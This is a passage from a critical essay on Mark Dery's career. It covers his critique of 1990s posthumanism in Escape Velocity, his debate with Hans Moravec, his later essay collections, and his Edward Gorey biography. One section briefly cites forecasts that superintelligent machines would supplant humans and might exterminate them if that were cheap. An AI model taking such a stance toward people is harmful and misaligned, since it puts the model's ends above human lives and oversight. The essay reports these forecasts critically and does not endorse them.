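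These comparisons are funny and often exact, but they prove less than Dery seems to want. An idea can look like the Rapture and still be correct. Since he finds the same pattern in Marxism and capitalism, readers can't use it to decide which predictions to believe. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier later used the same word, eschatologies, for the views of Moravec and Drexler. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* he added that they seemed to follow almost inevitably from a picture of the world that eminent thinkers largely accepted. Lanier's version is more demanding, because a critic then has to say which part of the picture is wrong. When Lovink asked whether cyberculture needed a "digital atheism", Dery said ordinary logic and an "embodied politics" would do. He comes closer to ridicule with John Perry Barlow, who expected a planetary mind to awaken once as many people were online as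 there are neurons in a brain.

The political part of the argument is stronger. According to MIT Technology Review's *Lost in Cyberspace* (1997), Dery feared that these fantasies would distract people from "the devastation of nature, the unraveling of the social fabric" and the gap between a technical elite and minimum-wage workers. Anyone who expects to leave the planet has less reason to look after it, or to worry about who gets left behind. Dery's best example of this attitude, better than the space colonies, comes from the writer Douglas Rushkoff, who said that a homeless man dragging a cardboard box was engaged in "social hacking" rather than looking for shelter. Dery replied that this turned the man's misery into a kind of performance art.

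Dery then argues that nobody has left the body behind. Political fights over abortion, fetal tissue and AIDS treatment were fights over what could be done to people's bodies. Dery wrote that issues of power were "anchored in the physical bodies of the governed", at least for the foreseeable future, a line that the Australian consultant Roger Clarke quotes in *Roger Clarke's Book Review of 'Escape Velocity'* (1996).

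Dery's last doubt is about the person being uploaded. He thinks that if tiny machines ate away a brain and copied it into computer memory, the copy might wake up and find that "an ineffable something had gotten lost in translation". He closes with Gabe, a character in Pat Cadigan's *Synners*, who finds himself adrift in cyberspace and wants to scream but has "nothing to scream with". This is more an intuition than an argument, and by calling the something "ineffable" Dery avoids saying what it is. Vinge put a similar worry more precisely in Kelly's *Singular Visionary* (1995), a *Wired* interview. He said he dreamed of being much smarter and living forever, then admitted that this might resemble many people's idea of hell. An unimproved mind would run out of things to do in 10,000 years, like a tape loop, while one that kept growing would end up like a thimble of dye poured into the Atlantic,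 its original color no longer visible.

### Moravec and the second stage of the rocket

In 1993, Dery asked Moravec what intelligent robots would do to society and the economy. Goertzel quotes Moravec as answering that the socioeconomic implications were "largely irrelevant". Moravec said it did not matter what people did, because they were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth and that what mattered in the long run was what was left over, and he asked whether anyone now minded that the dinosaurs were extinct.

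Dery said he "wouldn't create a homology between failed reptilian strains" and the people on the lowest rungs of the economic ladder.

"But I would," said Moravec.

Moravec's answer conflates a prediction with a value judgment. He may be right that machines will overtake people, but it doesn't follow that what happens to people in the meantime is unimportant. Dery rejects the comparison to a rocket stage without giving a reason, so Moravec only has to accept it. Dery needed to point out that a rocket stage feels nothing when it falls away, while a person who loses a livelihood to a robot suffers the loss now, whatever the robots of the distant future find interesting.

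Goertzel allowed that Moravec was "playing Devil's Advocate", though he gave no evidence and still found the remarks disturbing. Blair's interview from the early 1990s gives this reading some support. In it, Moravec predicted that robots would put people out of work and discussed a pension plan to deal with this, so he had thought about the matter he told Dery was irrelevant. But he held the underlying view in earnest. In *The Age of Robots*, from the same year as the exchange, he wrote that humanity would have "produced a worthy successor" or else transformed itself, depending on one's point of view. In *Superhumanism*, a profile of Moravec, Charles Platt reported that he expected robots to match people by 2040 and then displace them, and that he asked whether anybody really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". Moravec seems to have thought that pensions mattered for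 a few decades but were trivial over a few thousand years. If he exaggerated for Dery's benefit, it was probably not by much.

Goertzel raises a better objection to Dery in passing. He shared most of the Extropians' technological hopes but wanted what he called "a humanist transhumanism". If that is possible, indifference to the poor comes from the libertarian politics rather than from the wish to outgrow the body. He once tested the Extropians by proposing on their mailing list that compassion was a universal ethical principle. Some members insulted him, a few offered refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, and then the list returned to its earlier discussion. So Dery was right about Moravec's associates, but Goertzel's own views are a reason not to assume that every posthumanist thinks like Moravec.

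### Machines smarter than people

Near the end of *Escape Velocity* (p. 312 of the British edition), Dery discusses the prospect of machines more intelligent than their makers. He quotes a writer, whom Clarke identifies only as "a recent writer", saying that such creatures would "become the principal actors". According to this writer, whether the machines would "rub us out" if people got in their way would "probably depend on the expense".

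Vinge (1993) said much the same in *Technological Singularity*, which announced the "imminent creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence" and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He told Kelly that machines as smart as people would soon lead to smarter ones, which would end the human era. He called this a "singularity" because nobody could know what lay beyond it, and he expected it within fifty years, if at all.

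Clarke thought it naive to print such a warning as if it were news, since the robots in Karel Čapek's play had followed the same scenario 75 years earlier, when Čapek introduced the word "robot". Clarke was right about the precedent, though the warning may still be a good one. He did not mention another problem for Dery, which is that nobody in the passage escapes anything. A forecast that machines might exterminate people if doing so was worthwhile fits poorly with a theology of the ejector seat. Vinge, who told Kelly that his apocalyptic vision was "very narrow", fits that theology less well than Moravec or McKenna.

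### *Wired* and the end of politics

Moravec thought robots would make politics irrelevant, and Dery read *Wired* as predicting that markets would do the same. He told Lovink that the magazine's typical reader was a man in his thirties earning $81,000 a year, and that it reassured such men that they were still teenage hackers underneath. He thought the design, part corporate annual report and part psychedelic poster, served that purpose by letting managers experience deregulation as rebellion.

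Dery's more serious charge concerned democracy. In one of his replies to Rheingold, he wrote that the "end of politics" predicted in *Wired* was "merely a blind for the final triumph of a radically deregulated market". He quoted Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, who had told the *Los Angeles Times* that "elites basically drive civilization". Dery called this outlook a "Dictatorship of the Nerdoisie". He considered the democratic state, for all its faults, the last barrier protecting individual rights from unaccountable corporations.

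When Lovink asked how seriously anyone should take this material, Dery said he took it as seriously as powerful people did. Corporate lobbyists were already helping to write legislation, so it mattered whom they listened to. He pointed to the lecture fees that companies paid the management writer Tom Peters and the conservative futurist George Gilder, who he thought were both repeating ideas associated with *Wired*'s executive editor, Kevin Kelly. The fees show that executives liked hearing these ideas, but not that anyone acted differently because of them. A company that already wanted less regulation might well pay a speaker to say that deregulation was the future.

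Dery proposed a "progressive, pragmatic futurism" instead. He wanted people first to attack the free-market futurism of Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, and Alvin Toffler, author of *The Third Wave*, and then to bring the discussion of technology back to "the noisy, dirty here and now". He said he would rather have a constitutional democracy steer his future than a market that its admirers praised for being out of control. His proposal was more a call for better discussion than a plan, and he named no laws, institutions or technologies that he wanted.

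### Critics and replies

Clarke, who had taken the book on holiday hoping to learn from it, found its thesis only on pages 10 to 17 and 316 to 319, about a dozen of its 376 pages. He suspected that an editor had added it to hold together a "disjointed collection of essays". Some admirers described the book similarly. Gerald Jonas of *The New York Times*, whom Dery quotes on his page for *Escape Velocity*, praised "a lively compendium of dispatches" from the far reaches of the avant-garde. But Conomos, in *Countering cyber desire* (1996), found the argument throughout the book, in Dery's insistence on staying "earth-bound" whenever his subjects sought transcendence. Clarke is right that the explicit argument gets little space, but the chapters on art contribute to it by showing how people acted on the wish to be rid of the body.

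Clarke also complained that Dery treated scattered outliers as a trend. Dery's reply to Lovink about having the ear of the powerful answers this objection for *Wired*, but not for the technopagans, whom lobbyists were not consulting. By February 1998 Dery had a broader answer, telling Hudson in *Just One Question for Mark Dery* that cyberculture was no longer a fringe. Roughly 60 percent of American households still had no computer, but automation, outsourcing and the "permanent temp" affected everyone. This is plausible, but it concerns the computerized economy, which is not the subject of most of *Escape Velocity*.

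Clarke's last complaint was that Dery criticized *Mondo 2000*'s founders for having no wish to "change the system" and then proposed no changes himself. Clarke listed places where Dery could have done so. For instance, Dery says that technological progress will worsen inequality and that telecommuting has been a curse for housewives, but moves on both times. *MIT Technology Review* agreed that he had no solutions but thought his plea for society to face the problems was "a firm step in the right direction". Clarke wanted a book for people who were building and using networks, which Dery had never set out to write, but Dery's call for pragmatism does raise the question of what to do.

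Other critics said that the people Dery accused the futurists of forgetting, including the post-industrial workforce, "spent the whole book offstage". Dery did not dispute this in 1998, and told Hudson that he was sharpening the politics of his next book, *The Pyrotechnic Insanitarium*, partly in response. The charge was fair, and more damaging than Clarke's count of pages, because *Escape Velocity* portrays many would-be cyborgs but only mentions the minimum-wage masses.

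Lovink objected to Dery's treatment of Stelarc, an artist who called the human body obsolete. Dery had quoted a neuropsychiatrist, Richard Restak, who considered Stelarc's ideas "pathological" and compared them to fantasies of world destruction. Lovink saw no need for a diagnosis, because he thought Stelarc was showing how people take technology and power into themselves, which was simply part of reality. Dery answered that he had gone to Restak mainly to find out whether the proposed improvements to the body were medically feasible, which he believed no critic had done. He added that Stelarc rejected readings like Lovink's and wanted audiences to take the performances literally, as research into the next stage of evolution.

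Dery has the stronger argument on feasibility, because an artist who claims to be doing research can hardly object to someone consulting a doctor. He is less convincing on interpretation. Stelarc's work can still be political even though he refuses to discuss politics, as Dery himself insisted when he asked for "a politics of posthumanism". Dery also printed the diagnosis.

### "At least for the moment"

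Rheingold, who had written enthusiastically about online communities, was the friendliest of these critics. He said Dery was the first opponent of digital life to persuade him that they knew "a cyborg from a hole in the ground", but he wanted to hear about the fun side of posthumanism. Dery admitted that he felt its appeal. He liked the thought of flying without a body through cyberspace, and of a mind large enough to hold all human knowledge. He especially liked O.B. Hardison's image of a human consciousness loaded into a space probe and drifting away on solar sails. But he also asked what would be lost. He said he had never stopped being haunted by a scene in *The Silicon Man*, a novel by the same Charles Platt who profiled Moravec, in which a man uploaded against his will realizes that he will never hold his wife and child again.

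In the same reply, and again in the interview he sent Lovink on May 31, 1996, Dery called posthumanism "an altogether science-fictional notion (at least for the moment)". He was judging the technology of 1996 and marked the judgment as provisional. By April 2026, machine intelligence had advanced so far that Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, took Moravec's "vindication" as given and asked what had first convinced him of "the primacy of compute", the idea that progress depends above all on raw computing power. Faster computers do not, however, settle the question of uploading.

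Moravec would have had to answer Dery's political argument even if the machines had arrived on every date he predicted. On page 277, Dery asked how the promised changes would affect the elderly poor in South Central Los Angeles and unemployed high-school dropouts on Long Island.

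## Later books, essays and teaching since 1999

Early in 1998 David Hudson, who ran a website about internet culture, noticed that the description of Dery's next book never mentioned the internet, and he asked whether Dery was bored with the subject. Dery replied that cyberculture was no longer a fringe and that its way of thinking had become "part of the ambient noise of our mental lives". If so, a critic could study the Information Age as well in a theme park or a militia camp as on a bulletin board, which explains why Dery mostly studied it through subjects outside the internet from then on.

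### *The Pyrotechnic Insanitarium*

*The Pyrotechnic Insanitarium* came out in February 1999. Dery took the title from an old nickname for Coney Island, the Brooklyn amusement district. According to Metroactive's reviewer, the Dreamland park there burned in 1911 and circus animals ran through the streets. In an interview around the time of publication, Dery told the writer Roy Christopher that he wanted to know whether forces such as the gap between rich and poor were really pulling the country apart, or whether Americans only felt that way because of the approaching millennium and an overexcited press.

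He looked for the answer in extreme cases, including Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995 and had visions of black helicopters. He also considered Heaven's Gate, a California group whose members killed themselves in 1997, believing that aliens would collect them. The group's members came closer than anyone in *Escape Velocity* to acting on the wish to leave the body. Dery also wrote about Nike, Disney's planned town of Celebration, Florida, and the popularity of inflatable dolls of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*.

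Dery told Hudson he wanted to balance Marxist analysis with the playfulness of Roland Barthes. This meant looking for the economic causes of fads that seemed unrelated to politics, while admitting that people's lives contain more than domination and resistance to it. He had no patience with critics who found rebellion in television cartoons. He said the only revolution anyone would carry out from an armchair was Nike's "Revolution in Fitness", an advertising campaign set to a Beatles song. He had made much the same complaint about culture jamming two years earlier.

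"Cotton Candy Autopsy", the essay on evil clowns that Dery later put online for anyone to republish, is a good example of how he worked. He collected Krusty from *The Simpsons*, the Joker, Stephen King's Pennywise and the serial killer John Wayne Gacy, who had performed as Pogo the Clown, and asked what they had in common. His answer, which Samuel Love quotes in *The Clown at Midnight*, was "the duplicity implied by the frozen grins and false gaiety of clowns".

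This explains why a clown might frighten someone, but not why clowns frightened Americans in the 1990s in particular, since the makeup is much older. Gacy's arrest in 1978 and King's novel *It* in 1986 account for the timing better.

Dery goes further in his reading of the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against industrial society. Dery told Christopher he was struck that Kaczynski wrote his manifesto on a battered typewriter but never counted it among the machines he condemned. Following the novelist J.G. Ballard, Dery thought that typewriters had shaped their users too, by training them to think in the straight lines of the assembly line. In this reading, Kaczynski wanted to rescue human nature from technology but overlooked how much technology had already shaped him.

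Dery's point was that nobody can say exactly where the person stops and the tool begins, and that people find this upsetting. Kaczynski's manifesto allows revolutionaries some modern technology to spread their message, which answers a charge of hypocrisy but not Dery's point. Dery saw a milder case in the mail-order catalogues that sold factory-made "distressed" antiques to customers who missed the human touch.

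The Publishers Weekly reviewer admired Dery's knack for connecting seemingly unrelated things, especially in the essays on conspiracy, the grotesque and the fear of technology, but thought he had padded the book with minor topics. Hudson wrote in *Salon* that there was a serious warning beneath the fun, in a line Grove Atlantic still uses to sell the paperback. The harshest review was in Kirkus Reviews (1999), whose reviewer liked the Coney Island essay best and warned that a critic of such a fast-changing culture can easily "mistake the fad for the trend".

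Later events bear out *Kirkus*'s complaint only in part. On his website, Dery presents the book as a forecast of, among other things, conspiracy theories, anti-government militias, survivalists and angry white men. He has a fair claim to these, although militias had been front-page news since the Oklahoma City bombing, so he deserves credit more for taking them seriously than for foresight. His list omits the Munch dolls and Jim Carrey's talking backside, which the book also covers, and *Kirkus* was right about those.

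### Fast machines and slow bodies

Christopher also asked Dery about the speed of technological progress. Dery replied that technology was accelerating away from human psychology, which was "still bounded and shaped by those evolutionary artifacts we call bodies". He didn't think anyone could slow it down. David Shenk, a critic of information overload, kept his television in a closet, and Dery called this a "bunker mentality". He was also unimpressed by designers and techno musicians who imitated the speed instead of making sense of it. He said people would have to live with the disorientation while holding on to unfashionable "humanist" ideas of social justice and political change. They would also have to learn to be moral without the old assurances about God, progress and the free market.

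The gap between fast machines and slow bodies doesn't by itself lead to a concern for social justice, as Moravec's indifference had shown. Dery's argument also depends on the premise that slow creatures matter for their own sake, which he again takes for granted.

He returned to the subject in May 2007 in Arteuna's *Entrevista con Mark Dery*, a Spanish-language interview by Andrés Lomeña Cantos. Lomeña asked about Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who expected mind uploading to make people immortal. Dery repeated his comparison with the Rapture and traced the idea to St. Paul's contempt for the flesh. This time he also attributed it to photography, television and virtual reality, which he thought had increasingly separated mind and body until people forgot that their minds were still tied to bodies.

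Around 1999 Dery counted human psychology among the things that change slowly, because the body shaped it. In 2007 he counted only the body as slow, and described the mind as a product of culture, resculpted every day by the information it took in. He didn't mention this shift, which makes the case against Kurzweil harder to make. If bodies shape minds, a mind without a body would be quite different, but if culture does most of the shaping, it is less obvious what an uploaded mind would lose. Dery still treated the idea of separating the self from its body as absurd, but he didn't argue the point.

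Dery was more persuasive about the metaphors people used for the internet. Libertarians in the 1990s liked to call it an electronic frontier. Dery said anyone who knew the frontier's history should find the comparison odious, since the West meant massacre for Native Americans and the danger of lynching for anyone Black, Chinese or Mexican. He preferred to picture the internet as a deep ocean, with mass culture near the surface and stranger subcultures in the dark below. He warned that metaphors have hidden drawbacks, and his own has one, because it casts the members of those subcultures as exotic wildlife and the critic as a diver who goes down to look at them.

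Dery had also lost some of the hope he had placed in bulletin boards in 1993. By 2007 blogs and Wikipedia had made it easy for anyone to publish, and admirers were talking about the wisdom of crowds. Dery agreed that a million connected minds could gather data and solve problems, but he said he couldn't hear the phrase without wincing, and pointed out that Americans had overwhelmingly supported the war in Iraq. That example is a better argument against trusting majorities than against the web, since most of those Americans got the case for war from politicians and television rather than from working it out together online. Dery said he didn't want to come across as a neoconservative grandson of José Ortega y Gasset, the Spanish philosopher who distrusted the masses.

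### Teaching, editing and essays

Around the time he spoke to Christopher, Dery became editor of *ArtByte*, a magazine of digital art. He wanted to turn it into a "smart, snarky" magazine of digital culture for readers who enjoyed information overload but also wanted to think about it. The University of California, Irvine, appointed him a Chancellor's Distinguished Fellow in January 2000. From 2001 to 2009 he taught media criticism, literary journalism and the essay in New York University's journalism department, and in the summer of 2009 he was a visiting scholar at the American Academy in Rome. In 2017 he taught a Yale School of Art course, "Dark Aesthetics", on the Gothic, the grotesque, the uncanny and the abject. He now runs an editorial consultancy, where he coaches writers of journalism, memoir, biography, essays and opinion at every stage of their careers.

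He also planned books that are not among the four he lists today. He told Christopher about one on the insect as a cultural icon and another on the social history of irony, and in 2007 he was working on *Paradise Lust*, about the online war between the sexual revolution and moralizing politics.

His fourth project survived as an essay. Around 1999 he wanted to write about Hannibal Lecter, the cannibal with expensive tastes from Thomas Harris's novels, as a figure for the age of Martha Stewart and the SUV. "Eat the Rude" appeared on the website Boing Boing in February 2015, when Lecter had a television series. In a selection of his work, Dery summarizes the essay as being about what Lecter's tastes reveal about Americans' class insecurities. It follows the method he had described to Hudson, looking for the economics beneath pop culture that seems apolitical.

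In 2012 the University of Minnesota Press published a second collection, *I Must Not Think Bad Thoughts: Drive-By Essays on American Dread, American Dreams*. The synopsis on AbeBooks describes an America "where chaos is the new normal", whereas in 1999 Dery was still asking whether the chaos was real. The essays' subjects range from Lady Gaga to the apocalypse. Dery's website lists R.U. Sirius, the former editor of *Mondo 2000*, among the people who interviewed him about the book.

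Boing Boing was his main outlet in these years. His selection includes ten pieces published there between 2011 and 2015, among them long essays on the giant squid, the rat and the ecological cost of the suburban lawn. He later wrote for Hyperallergic, LitHub, *The Daily Beast* and *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, and in 2022 he published ten essays on Medium. In 2023 and 2024 he reviewed books for 4Columns, an arts-criticism site. Its final issue came out on June 26, 2026, according to Anderson's *Remembering 4Columns* (2026).

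Dery returned to the subject of conspiracy theories in 2021. In May he wrote in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* that Mark Crispin Miller, a media critic and professor at New York University, had once studied conspiracy theories and now promoted them. Dery had quoted Miller to Lomeña in 2007 on how people had taken over Big Brother's job of watching. In November he published a close reading of a manifesto by Jacob Chansley, the "QAnon Shaman", in LitHub. In his early work *Culture Jamming*, Dery had hoped that people who learned to read the media skeptically would be harder to fool. Miller's case weakens that hope if Dery is right about Miller, who was a professional skeptic and still fooled himself.

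### Edward Gorey

Dery wrote about music again in *All the Young Dudes: Why Glam Rock Matters*, a short e-book from 2013. He published another short work, *England My England: Anglophilia Explained*, in 2018. His biography of Edward Gorey, an American artist whom many readers took for an Englishman, came out the same year.

Edward Gorey (1925–2000) wrote and drew small, beautifully made books, often with Victorian or Edwardian settings, in which terrible things happen to children. In March 2011 Dery reported for *The New York Times* on Gorey's growing influence since his death. Dery's *Born to Be Posthumous*, the first biography of Gorey, followed seven years later. *The New Yorker*, *The Spectator* and *The Times Literary Supplement* reviewed it.

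Dery's main interpretive claim is that Gorey's sexuality influenced his work. He defended it in a December 2019 essay in *The Gay & Lesbian Review* on the gay themes and allusions in Gorey's books and the queerness of his overall style. Some critics had objected to this side of the biography, and Dery called their reaction a "moral panic". That is unfair to anyone who only doubted the evidence, because a biographer can find an allusion without showing that the artist put it there. But leaving the subject out would not have been neutral either, since biographers seldom hesitate to discuss a heterosexual artist's marriages.

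He had tried this kind of reading before. In 2011 he wrote about Ernest Hemingway's "anxious masculinity", and in 2015 he found a macho streak in *The Elements of Style*, the writing manual by William Strunk and E.B. White. In 2022 he took the other side on Jean-Michel Basquiat, complaining that "the life blocks our view of the work". The positions are compatible, since Basquiat's fame and his death from heroin had become a myth that people saw instead of the paintings, but a critic has to judge in each case whether the life helps explain the work.

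### Silicon Valley again

On the front page of his website, Dery describes *Escape Velocity* as a critique of the "libertarian bro" ideology of the 1990s, which he says "still shapes the politics of Silicon Valley kingpins", though he doesn't name any. This summary covers only politics, which was one part of the book's argument in 1996. Most of the book was about people who wanted to escape their bodies.

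"How Stoicism Became Broicism", which Dery published on Medium in April 2022, helps explain the change. It is about the appeal of "self-absorbed Roman philosopher-kings" to rich men in technology. The Stoics taught people to accept death as part of nature, whereas the Extropians wanted to abolish it. If the readers of *Wired* in 1996 and the admirers of Marcus Aurelius in 2022 share an ideology, it must lie in their politics, or perhaps their self-absorption.

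Two more of the Medium essays touch on *Escape Velocity* less directly. In "'I is an Other'", Dery asked whether the self is just a story people tell to hold together a "bundle of partly autonomous systems". If so, his old worry that mind uploading would lose an "ineffable something" needs restating, because there may be no single thing to lose. In the other essay, he described taking psilocybin, which he said gave him "a master class in the alien strangeness of language". His experience might seem to support Terence McKenna's theory about mushrooms and language.
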